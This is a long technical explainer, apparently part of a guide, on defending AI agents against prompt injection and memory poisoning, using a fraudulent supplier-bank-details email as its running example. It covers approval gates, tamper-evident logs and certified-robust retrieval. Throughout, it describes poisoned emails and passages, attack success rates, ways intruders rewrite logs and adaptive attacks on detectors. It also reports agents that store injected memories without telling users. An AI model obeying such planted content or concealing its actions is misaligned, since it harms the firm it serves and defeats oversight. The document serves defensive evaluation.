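5. If the approver refuses, no money moves. If the approver accepts, the software makes a trusted copy of the number for use with the payment tool, and the payment goes out.

The original note stays untrusted. The assistant can use the approved copy for later payments without asking again, but needs a new approval to use it with a different sensitive tool.

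### PerMIT's two theorems

The theorem called Action Integrity covers values in sensitive tool calls. In the notation used earlier for the no-escalation promise, if event $\tau_i$ calls a sensitive tool $t$ with values $v_1, \ldots, v_k$, then

$$\forall n:\quad \mathrm{typed}(v_n)\ \lor\ \exists j \le i:\ \tau_j = \mathrm{approve}(v_n, t)$$

By the time of the call, the user has either typed the exact value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved that exact value for that tool. The proof covers every way a value can reach such a tool. A value that the planner writes out must match something the user typed or already approved for that tool, and a handle always triggers the gate.

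The theorem assumes that labels reflect the true source of each entry, that stored entries never change and that the gate displays values faithfully. It also assumes that an approval means the user intends that value for that tool. This last assumption fails if a manager clicks without reading or a model makes a mistake.

Unlike Louck's tokens, PerMIT's approvals don't cover the amount, the purpose, the time or the other values in the call. Suppose the manager approves Marlow's new account and later types an amount meant for another supplier. The assistant could combine the two in a payment that nobody approved as a whole, a limit that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Reusable approvals mean fewer prompts, but for payments, single-use ones seem worth the extra prompts.

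The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, covers the planner's behaviour. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, whose untrusted content may differ in any way. Then

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}_P(\rho_2)$$

$\mathrm{DT}$ is the display transcript, a complete record of what the gate showed and what the approver decided. $\mathrm{Beh}_P$ is the sequence of the planner's operations, tool calls and replies. This is noninterference, except that untrusted text can affect the planner in ways that also change the display transcript.

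The proof goes one step at a time. Both runs start with the same trusted information, typed input and random choices, so the planner takes the same first step in each. If that step displays nothing, the reply is a fixed message, a handle or trusted text, and is the same in both runs. If it displays something, the transcripts match, so the approver sees the same thing and makes the same decision. Either way, the planner has the same information at the next step.

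Reasoning Integrity needs the same assumptions about labels, stored entries and displays, and both runs must follow the same schedule. It doesn't require the approver to be right, so an attacker can still influence the assistant by getting something harmful displayed and approved. It doesn't cover timing, whether a run finishes, or compromised software.

The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems for the main single-user design. Some extensions, including batch approvals and shared memory, have only paper proofs. For now, Jiang and colleagues provide the Lean files only on request, so a reviewer who wants to rely on the proof should ask for them. Whether the product's software matches the design needs a separate check.

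### Results with different approvers

Jiang and colleagues ran PerMIT on Trojan Hippo Bench with five approvers. The table gives the range across four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. Utility is the harmonic mean over the seven types of legitimate tasks.

| Approver | Attack success | Legitimate values refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0–10% | None | 86–96% |
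| Always decides correctly | 0% | None | 86–96% |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 9–14% | 79–90% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B, a small model | 0% | 17–26% | 67–80% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, a slightly larger one | 0% | 8–32% | 50–80% |

In the top row, 80% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2.5 with chunk search and no defence, but only 10% succeeded with PerMIT and an approver that refused nothing. The rest of the system must therefore have stopped most of them. Jiang and colleagues note that the reader sometimes returns clean text or refuses to cooperate with an attack, so the harmful value may never reach the gate.

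The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how well the model approvers work. When everything was accepted, attacks succeeded on only two of the four models, 10% of the time on each. If each rate is based on 20 attacks, as in the benchmark's other configurations, the approvers had only about four attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded. These attacks also tried to send private information to a stranger's email address, which is easier to recognise as wrong than a false account number for a real supplier.

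Jiang and colleagues say they did not search for adaptive attacks against live verifiers. The detectors tested by Nasr and colleagues performed much worse against adaptive attacks, so a reviewer should expect a higher miss rate from an attacker who can practise on the same approver. The approver also has to read the untrusted value, which lets an attacker try to persuade it through free text such as the body of an email, though not through an account field that accepts only digits.

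The study also did not measure how people would cope with the gate. With models as approvers, the agents requested 98 to 125 approvals in 120 ordinary checks, about one per check. Reusing approvals would reduce this over time, but a new user could face a long series of mostly harmless prompts, like the one that made Anthropic's testers careless.

### The error rate inside the guarantee

If the software works as designed, it can prevent the assistant from paying an account number that nobody typed or approved. It can't guarantee that the assistant never pays a false account number, because that also depends on whether the approver can recognise one. The approver therefore acts as a detector at this step, and can miss false account numbers or reject correct ones.

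However, the detection problem is much smaller than the one an email filter faces, because the approver judges only the values the assistant is about to use, not every email and note. The gate shows the exact value and its source, and a human approver can phone Marlow for information that no filter has. Each decision also goes into a log, so if a false number gets through, the firm can find the approval and the payments that followed.

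A developer who presents the whole system as a guarantee should therefore also report how often the approver accepts false bank details, because a miss rate measured on dangerous coding commands is a poor substitute for that figure.

### Approvals shared between users

PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that people don't all have to check the same entry. Once $N$ different users have approved an entry for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed" and later users can use it without checking. If someone rejects the entry before then, it can no longer be confirmed this way, but it becomes eligible again if $m$ users from a panel of up to $k$ further users accept it.

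Suppose the attacker controls at most $f$ user identities, of which at most $f_s$ can sit on a panel. Let $q$ be the chance that an honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry, taken here to be the same for ordinary users and panel members. The probability that one attempt to promote a poisoned entry succeeds is at most

$$(1-q)^{N-f} + \sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s} \binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q)^h q^{\,k-f_s-h}$$

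Jiang and colleagues calculate the attacker's chance of success with $N=10$ users, of whom the attacker controls $f=2$, and a panel of $k=31$ members, of whom the attacker controls $f_s=1$. The panel needs $m=20$ votes to promote an entry, and each honest user or panel member recognises poison with probability $q=0.6$. A poisoned entry is promoted without a rejection if all eight honest users miss the poison, which has a probability of $0.4^8$, or about 0.07%. It is promoted through the panel if at least 19 of the 30 honest members are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.83%. The attacker's total chance of success is 0.896%.

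Requiring more initial approvals can't bring the bound below 0.83%, because $N$ doesn't appear in the panel's part of the formula. The bound is for a single attempt. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.896% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%.

The assumed 60% catch rate matters even more. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of poisoned entries, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the formula would give a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion promotion attempts and found no strategy that exceeded the bound. This supports the mathematics, but they set the reviewers' catch rates themselves, so the simulations don't show that real reviewers would catch enough poisoned entries.

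Reviewers who make the same mistakes weaken the protection further. The calculation assumes that each honest reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the poison even when earlier reviewers missed it. In the extreme case where all reviewers use the same model and always agree, the chance that eight of them miss the poison is 40%, not 0.07%. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that more poisoned entries were promoted and more good ones were removed when reviewers' decisions were correlated, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

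Their live experiment went against this advice by using a single model family in each community of up to 90 agents. None of the 12 planted injections became community-confirmed, but with so few attempts, the true confirmation rate could still be as high as about 22%.

Supplier bank details would be particularly risky to share this way. If a thief sends the Marlow email to all of Marlow's customers, ten firms may approve the false number because they all believed the same email.

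## Checking that activity cannot be hidden

If someone approves the false account number by mistake, the firm has to work out afterwards what the assistant did. That depends on the three conditions meant by "the agent cannot hide its activity": everything the agent does leaves a record, nobody can alter a record unnoticed, and the user is told what happened.

### A single route for every action

The simplest way to record everything is to give the agent only one way to act. Suppose a separate payment service holds the firm's bank credentials. The assistant sends it a request, and the service writes a log entry, applies the gate's rule, makes the payment and logs the result. The assistant can't pay anyone without leaving a record, because it doesn't have the credentials.

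Security engineers call a component like this a reference monitor, and usually trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Every action goes through it, which engineers call complete mediation.
- The agent can't alter it or its log.
- It is small and simple enough for someone to check that it works.

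Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, applies the idea to agents on personal computers. Agents submit requests to a program called PunkGo, whose committer turns them into log entries in a fixed order. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete record of agent actions on their own hardware, but the paper's formal goal covers only "capability-gated" actions, which are those that go through PunkGo's permission check. If an agent can reach the disk or the network some other way, the goal doesn't cover what it does there. Some details in the log, such as how much output a command produced, also come from whoever submitted the request. A reviewer should therefore ask which fields the monitor observed directly.

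Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) say in *Agent Flight Recorder* that their system does not try to guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, and the rest of the log may not show that one is missing. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had replaced the recorder, but an action might still bypass it.

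### Finding actions that leave no record

The largest gap is usually a shell, which lets the agent run any command on a computer. The log may contain a single entry, "ran month_end.sh", for a script that changed forty files and sent two emails. The firm can remove the shell, or run it on a machine with no credentials and no network connection, so that the agent still has to go through the monitor for any consequential action.

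Some tools also do more than their names suggest. Accepting a meeting invitation may send an email to the organiser, and opening a web page sends a request to someone else's server. A developer who logs only the tools marked as "writing" would miss both.

Memory writes are easy to overlook because they have no immediate effect outside the system. When a separate program such as Mem0 makes them, they may not appear in a log of the agent's tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording every transfer of data between the model's input, the conversation history, the memory and the outside world. For a memory write, the record includes who wrote the entry, where its content came from and what label it received.

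The paper tests this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault such as a lost trust label or a reused approval. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the full transfer records revealed 98.3%. Neither method raised a false alarm on the 120 ordinary runs. The researchers chose both the faults and the fields in the records, so a real incident could involve a fault they did not test and fields they did not record. But the gap is plausible, since a log of tool calls does not record faults that occur while software is summarising a conversation or merging two notes.

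A reviewer can look for missing records by comparing the log with evidence that the assistant doesn't produce:

- Run the assistant for a week in a test environment, then compare its log with the test bank's statement, the mail server's list of sent messages and copies of the memory store from before and after. Every difference should have a log entry.
- List every password, key and network connection available to the assistant's process. Any that could move money without the payment service is a gap.
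- Use each tool once with harmless data, including tools that supposedly only read, and check what the log recorded.
- Switch the logger off and request a test payment. The payment service should refuse it.

The first of these is ordinary bank reconciliation, which the firm's accountant probably already does. It remains useful after the assistant goes live, because a software update can add a new route.

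### Hash chains

The second promise relies on a cryptographic hash function, which takes a text of any length and produces a short hash. For the common function SHA-256, the hash is 32 bytes long. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record and $H$ is the hash function, then

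$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together. Suppose the log has eight records, and the third is the payment to Marlow's false account. If someone later changes the account number in $r_3$, the stored $c_3$ no longer matches. Recomputing $c_3$ makes $c_4$ wrong, and so on up to $c_8$, the last hash, which engineers call the head of the log. So anyone who knows the true $c_8$ can discover a change to any of the eight records.

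But checking one record this way requires a lot of data. To show an auditor that $r_3$ is in the log, the firm would have to supply $c_2$ and every record from the fourth to the eighth. In a log of a million records, the firm might have to hand over nearly all of them.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing records in pairs. With eight records, it works as follows:

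1. The software hashes each record, which gives $m_1$ to $m_8$.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives $m_{12}$, $m_{34}$, $m_{56}$ and $m_{78}$.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives $m_{1234}$ and $m_{5678}$.
4. It hashes these two together to get the root, which serves as the head of the log.

To prove that the third record is in the log, the firm supplies the record and three hashes: $m_4$, $m_{12}$ and $m_{5678}$. The auditor hashes the record to get $m_3$, and then computes

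$$m_{34} = H(m_3 \,\|\, m_4), \qquad m_{1234} = H(m_{12} \,\|\, m_{34}), \qquad m_{\text{root}} = H(m_{1234} \,\|\, m_{5678})$$

If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, the record was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of $n$ records needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. A log of a million records needs 20 hashes, which take up only 640 bytes. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

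The tree can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, $m_{1234}$, when the log had four records. Now that there are eight, the firm supplies $m_{5678}$, and the auditor checks that hashing the two together gives the new root. If someone had rewritten one of the first four records, the check would fail. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, based their design on these two proofs, with auditors regularly challenging a log-keeper they don't trust. MemLineage also keeps its signed memory entries in a Merkle tree.

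### Why someone outside must hold the head

Hashes make a log tamper-evident, meaning that alterations can be detected, but they don't prevent alterations. An intruder who controls the server can still delete the whole log, or change a record and recompute every hash after it. The new chain is consistent, so only someone with an earlier copy of the head can tell that it is not the original.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, and the table gives the share of changes that their checking program detected.

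| Change to the log | No hashes | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Both, with roots stored outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second, rewritten version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last record because no later hash covered it. The Merkle tree caught them, but only because the simulated intruder did not change the stored hashes. The last row matters most to a reviewer because it covers an intruder who rewrites the log consistently. A product that advertises a "tamper-evident log" but keeps the only copy of the head on the same server offers no protection against such an intruder.

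The firm could send the head to its outside accountant, or to a service that signs and dates it. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a public blockchain, which they recommend when two organisations may end up in a dispute and have no agreed third party to trust. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. For a firm's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Write-once storage comes closer to being tamper-proof, but Crosby and Wallach point out that its security depends on the device working correctly.

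The interval between copies also matters. If the accountant receives the head every midnight, an intruder who takes over the server at five o'clock can rewrite the record of that day's payments without contradicting any saved copy. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar log for robots, suggests sending a copy after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For the accounts assistant, the payment service could release the money only after the accountant's system acknowledges the new head.

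Checking a hash detects tampering after the fact, with a far lower error rate than an email filter. The chance that an altered record happens to have the same SHA-256 hash as the original is about 1 in $10^{77}$. Because the check is mathematical, neither better wording nor a second attempt helps an attacker. False alarms can occur when software writes the same record in slightly different formats, which produces different hashes. A fixed format prevents this.

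In practice, the weak points are outside the mathematics. Someone has to compare the heads, and the firm needs a backup of the records, because a saved root can prove that a log existed but can't restore its contents. An intruder who controls the server can also add false entries with correct hashes, because the hashes protect only what was written before the takeover.

### When the agent does not mention what it saved

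The third promise is that the user hears what the agent did. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* tests what happens when the user sees only the agent's replies. In each test, the agent checks a mailbox that contains ordinary emails and one malicious email. It does this on a schedule, at the user's request, or at the user's request with the added instruction "tell me what you checked and what actions you took". The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at every stage, from the unreported memory write through to the later session.

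| Agent and model | Scheduled check | User requests the check | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code toolkit, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking helps a great deal, mostly because the user finds out. The agents still stored between 33.9% and 94.6% of the false memories when the user asked, so the user would have had to read the reply, recognise the problem and delete the entry. With the two Claude models, the reply did not reveal the problem in about a quarter of cases, even when the user explicitly asked. In a scheduled check, no user is present to ask.

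The percentages probably overstate the risk from a typical attack, because the study kept only the 108 of 200 false memories that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly. Those memories were already likely to affect that agent in later tests. The main tests used 56 of them, and a small language model judged the results. Some products also send the user no message during scheduled checks unless something seems urgent, so part of the concealment in the first column may come from notification settings.

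### Why the agent's own account is not a record

A language model writes the assistant's report of what it did, and the malicious email may still be in the model's input. The email could therefore influence the report as well as the action. Even without an attacker, the model may leave out a step that seems minor.

How much the user is told also depends on the model's style. MiniMax-M2.5 stored 98.2% of the false memories when the user requested the check, but concealed the attack in only 21.4% of cases because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies. The researchers warn that memory writes may become harder to notice as agents become more concise. A firm relying on a talkative model could lose this accidental protection with the next update.

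Having another model read the full log isn't a reliable substitute. When the researchers tried AgentDoG, a detector that examines everything an agent did during a task, it missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the agent built with the Claude Code toolkit. But their test software recorded every change to memory, which doesn't require judging whether a change is suspicious. An ordinary product can do the same, and the software that carries out the write should create the record.

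### Write notices and memory views

A write notice is a message that the software sends whenever memory changes. For the Marlow email, it might read: "Saved: Marlow Paper, account 4471 0926. Source: email from outside the firm. Replaces: account 2210 5583." The software should fill in these details from its own records, and should also send a notice after scheduled checks. Notices should go somewhere the assistant can't edit, because one sent to the shared inbox is of little use if the assistant is allowed to archive messages there.

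If the assistant saves 200 notes a day, a notice for each one would soon go unread. The firm could get immediate notices for bank details and a daily list of everything else. The software can choose between them by the type of field, without judging whether a note is malicious.

A memory view lets the user see what is stored now, including entries whose notices they missed. The study of OpenClaw and Hermes assumes that users seldom look, because some memories sit in files on a server and others in databases that people can't easily read. A useful view also has to show where each entry came from. According to *ZoneClaw* (2026), agents like OpenClaw load claims they wrote themselves in the same form as preferences the user confirmed. If the view copies that format, the false account number will look just like one the finance manager entered.

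A reviewer can test both features by having the assistant save a harmless fact from an outside email. The notice should arrive whether or not the assistant's reply mentions the fact, and the view should name the email as the source. PerMIT also records what its confirmation gate displayed, which would help show whether the manager had a fair chance to notice the false number.

### What a complete log leaves open

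Even a perfect log of the Marlow payment might contain only "Paid Marlow Paper 4,200, account 4471 0926, approved by finance manager". That entry is accurate and looks like any other supplier payment. The fraud becomes visible when someone compares the account number with Marlow's real one, or when Marlow asks why its invoice is overdue.

A log also records what the agent did but not why. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records, partly because it varies between models and providers may forbid logging it. They record the requested action, the rules applied, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed and which sources the agent had read. An investigator can therefore establish that the Marlow email was in the model's input before the payment, but can only infer that the email influenced the payment.

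Separate fields make such searches much easier. In one simulated incident, a text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, of which only one was relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only that entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the improvement in a real investigation could be smaller.

Recording an action doesn't stop it. Louck tested TMA-NM with one part removed at a time. Attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, up to 44% of the time, when the labels that record where text came from were removed. Without the hash-chained log, attack success stayed at 0% and the agents still completed 96% of legitimate tasks. A tamper-evident log helps developers investigate a poisoned-memory attack, but doesn't protect against one. Refusing any payment that has no log entry prevents unrecorded payments, but it wouldn't stop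 the payment to Marlow's false account, because that payment would have an entry.

### Using the log to recover

Once the firm discovers the fraud, it could restore the assistant's memory from a copy made before the email arrived, but that would also erase three weeks of legitimate notes. If the log links each note to its sources, the firm can instead remove the false number and everything derived from it, including the assistant's own note that it had paid that account. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this requires keeping the original conversation for as long as any memory based on it survives. A developer who deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps memories indefinitely would break those links.

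The paper also explains why a rollback can be incomplete. Deleting messages from the model's input doesn't undo a file change or a memory write that followed from them. The server running the model may also keep a cache of intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. In earlier tests that the paper cites, a cache left over after text was deleted from the input changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A firm that can't see its provider's cache should at least start a new session after a rollback.

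The firm must keep the log and the list of used approvals separate from anything it rolls back. Otherwise, after a rollback, last week's invoice could look unpaid and its approval unused, and the assistant could pay it again. A rollback can't recall money or emails, so the log should show which payments and messages had already gone out. The firm can then ask its bank to trace a payment.

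## Checking promises about answers drawn from retrieved documents

A rule that blocks payments doesn't prevent bad advice. Suppose the finance manager asks the accounts assistant which paper supplier has the best delivery record. The assistant searches a collection of reviews and trade articles, some of them planted by a rival supplier, Aldous Paper, and recommends Aldous. The manager places the order. The assistant has taken no consequential action, so the gate has nothing to block, even if every label is correct. The software could refuse to answer from untrusted text, but then the assistant couldn't use the web or most of the inbox.

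Certified robustness methods for retrieval-augmented generation guarantee that up to a fixed number of poisoned passages cannot change the answer, whatever those passages contain. Unlike the retrieval-time judge that Bhowmik tested, the basic method doesn't have to recognise poisoned passages.

### A vote among passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such defence, RobustRAG. An ordinary agent gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one passage containing "ignore the other reviews" can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so that a poisoned passage can corrupt only its own answer, and then combines the answers.

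If the question has a fixed list of possible answers, the assistant can combine the answers from different passages by voting. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, of which seven lead to the answer "Marlow", two to "Aldous", and one to neither. If the attacker can switch at most two votes from Marlow to Aldous, Marlow still wins by five to four. A third switch would make Aldous the winner by the same margin.

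In general, if the winner has $a$ votes, the runner-up has $b$ and the attacker can switch $c$, the winner is safe when

$$a - c > b + c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a - b > 2c$$

Adding new passages has much the same effect as rewriting old ones. The search still returns ten passages, so two planted ones push out the two lowest-ranked genuine ones. Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the remaining eight and require a lead of more than two. In the worst case, both lost passages had supported Marlow, and the result is again five to four.

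This argument holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence, because rewording a passage can't give it more than one vote. The defence therefore avoids the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exploited in detectors.

### What RobustRAG certified

Most questions don't come with a list of possible answers, so answers with the same meaning can be worded differently, such as "Marlow" and "Marlow Paper delivers most reliably". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and keeps the common ones. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords, without seeing the passages again.

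To certify an answer, the program works out which keywords the attacker could add to the final list or keep off it. It then generates an answer for every possible list and takes the worst. If more than 15 keywords are in doubt, there are too many combinations to try, and the program certifies nothing.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, with ten passages per question. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly when any one of the ten passages is poisoned.

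| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| News questions, short written answers | 71% | 38% |
| General questions, short written answers | 61% | 26% |
| Short biographies, scored out of 100 | 64.8 | 46.6 |

Certified accuracy on the news questions fell from 71% to 38% when the model had to write its answers instead of choosing from a list. Ordinary accuracy was 71%, slightly higher than the 69% without any defence. Each question-answering figure comes from only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

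For the remaining 62% of written news questions, the program could not rule out an attacker changing the answer, but this does not mean an attacker could change every one. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the same system, the attacker's answer appeared 15% of the time.

Certified accuracy also describes performance on a test set, not on a new question. The researchers calculated it from clean passages and known correct answers, and a firm has neither when its assistant is in use.

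With a simple vote, the firm can still check the margin. If at most two of ten passages are poisoned, the poison can change at most two votes, so it can't have changed the winner if the lead is five or more. A reviewer could ask that the assistant decline to answer when the lead is smaller. The winner may still be wrong, because honest reviewers make mistakes too.

### ReliabilityRAG and later methods

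Reducing passages to keywords loses a lot of information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead selects the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. The main model answers from each passage separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The main model then reads all the passages in the selected group together. If two groups are the same size, the program chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages, because attackers usually find it harder to reach the top of the search results.

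The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with an injected instruction in one of ten passages. "Top" and "bottom" are the poisoned passage's rank.

| Method | News: no attack | News: top | News: bottom | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: top | Biographies: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
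| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG did much better than RobustRAG on biographies and almost matched the undefended system when there was no attack. Three of its researchers had also worked on RobustRAG, so they had little reason to make it look bad. But these figures come from tests against particular attacks, so they aren't certified accuracies.

Its guarantee is also weaker in that it assumes at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the contradiction checker's error rates stay below certain limits. Under these assumptions, the chance of a poisoned passage entering the chosen group shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. If the checker never makes a mistake, the method works whenever fewer than half of the passages are poisoned.

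The limit on false contradictions gets stricter with more passages. With eight clean passages, the checker must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than 6.25% of clean pairs, and with 40, in fewer than 1.25%. Shen and colleagues report that their checker is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those accuracy figures include other kinds of error, so they don't show whether the checker meets the limits. The guarantee also depends on the checker detecting contradictions correctly, and an attacker can try to write a passage that fools it.

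*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes embeddings for many combinations of retrieved passages and chooses a combination close to most of the others. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the system reached 71% accuracy on one dataset and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. Its proof requires most combinations to be clean, meaning that they contain no poisoned passages. If each combination contains two of ten retrieved passages, this condition holds when two passages are poisoned (28 of 45 combinations are clean) but not when three are (21 of 45).

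However, the theorem limits how far poison can move the embedding, not how much it can change the answer. Two notes that differ only in Marlow's account number probably have very similar embeddings, so poison could replace one number with the other while barely moving the embedding. Tan and colleagues also focus on false information and exclude prompt injection.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to compare how each passage changes that model's internal state, and removes the outliers. Quan and colleagues prove that only clean passages remain if fewer than half were poisoned, the clean ones are similar enough to each other, and the poisoned ones are different enough from the clean ones. A firm can't check these similarities without knowing which passages are poisoned. The proof doesn't show that every false document is different enough, and a genuine notice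 with one digit changed probably wouldn't be. The method is best judged as a detector, with a theorem describing when it works.

Some methods keep retrieved passages apart without offering a certificate. The method in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) stops the model from relating one retrieved document to another while it processes them. It resisted a variety of attacks better than ordinary processing did, but the evidence is experimental, so a reviewer should ask how the method performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

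### The cap on poisoned passages

Every certificate depends on the maximum number of retrieved passages that the developer expects to be poisoned. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten retrieved passages are poisoned.

A low cap is reasonable for a popular question on a good search engine, because the attacker has to outrank many established websites, but it is less reasonable for a small collection. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five texts for each target question. The targeted systems also retrieved five passages, so the planted texts could fill all five places, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The planted texts can also support one another, a strategy that *Cordon-MAS* (2026) includes in its adaptive attacks.

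A low cap may be more plausible for larger collections, because a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences, cited in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), found that attacks were less effective on them. Defences in the search itself, such as those proposed in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), could also make a low cap more plausible by acting before any passage reaches the model.

A memory store is harder to defend because the attacker can keep sending emails. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) makes this objection to RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, and proposes a certificate for memory. The program retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times, and a judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The program returns an answer with the most common label.

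If $t$ of the 20 entries are poisoned, the chance $q$ that a draw contains at least one of them, and the bound $\delta$ on the attacker's success, are

$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{20-t}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}, \qquad \delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}q^i(1-q)^{5-i}$$

With one poisoned entry, a quarter of draws contain it, and the chance that at least three of five draws do is 10.4%. This bound rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and 68.4% with three. The same formula gives about 86% with four. So the certificate shows how much each extra entry helps the attacker, but it still needs a cap on the number of poisoned entries.

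SMSR also signs each entry. Like MemLineage's signatures, SMSR's block direct writes to the database but don't stop the assistant from writing a false note itself.

In 450 trials with one poisoned entry among about 20, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time, which is within the bound. A defence in the style of A-MemGuard, which has no certificate, let 3.8% of attacks succeed on a store of the same size. A certified defence therefore doesn't necessarily stop more attacks than an uncertified one.

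The way a product counts votes also affects whether attacks succeed. Clean answers often differ in wording, while poisoned ones tend to repeat the same false claim. If the program counts only identical strings, two matching false answers can therefore beat three correct ones. In a small test of 15 scenarios, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when the program matched strings, compared with 13.3% when it counted the judge's labels on the same answers.

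Sharma's proof assumes that the malicious label needs more than half of the votes to win, but the published procedure picks the most common label. With five answers this can cause a tie. With seven, which Sharma suggests for a tighter bound, three malicious answers beat two correct ones and two that are neither. Requiring more than half of the votes would fix this. A second problem with the labels is that a judge able to recognise malicious answers could discard them without a vote. The test scenarios specified both the correct answer and the malicious one, so a reviewer should ask what information the judge has in real use.

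A firm could also give each sender one vote, however many notes came from that sender. The attacker would then need several senders instead of several emails. This helps only if the firm can tell that the senders are independent, which is also the difficulty when two sources confirm a payment.

### Facts with too few votes

Voting also works only if enough passages contain the answer. Like A-MemGuard's comparison of notes, it doesn't help when a new supplier's account number appears in only one email, and it rejects a genuine change of bank details.

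Some answers require facts from several documents. Suppose the manager asks which supplier is cheapest including delivery, but one document lists prices and another lists delivery charges. Given either document alone, the model should answer "I don't know". RobustRAG ignores such answers and lowers its keyword threshold when few other answers remain. A single poisoned document that gives both figures could then provide the only remaining answer and determine the output.

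In this case, separating the passages has removed the honest evidence. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that could exploit this, from earlier work by Chang and colleagues, in which one document containing a complete, authoritative-looking chain of evidence was effective on questions that need several facts. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

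RobustRAG can also put several passages in each group, which gives the model more information for each vote but reduces the number of votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so one poisoned passage can control a quarter of the votes. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in ordinary accuracy, but certified accuracy fell.

A reviewer should therefore test the certificate on the firm's own questions. For each question, the developer can report how many passages contain the whole answer and how large the lead is. An average over general-knowledge questions could hide that questions about bank details have no protection.

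### Limits on poison and limits on authority

A voting certificate provides a guarantee that holds up to a fixed number of poisoned passages, whatever they contain. If there are more, the guarantee no longer applies and the attacker may control the whole answer.

The gate in Louck's defence limits the authority that poisoned content can gain. Extra copies of a false account number don't help an attacker get past the gate, so the guarantee doesn't require a cap on the number of poisoned copies. However, it covers payments but not answers.

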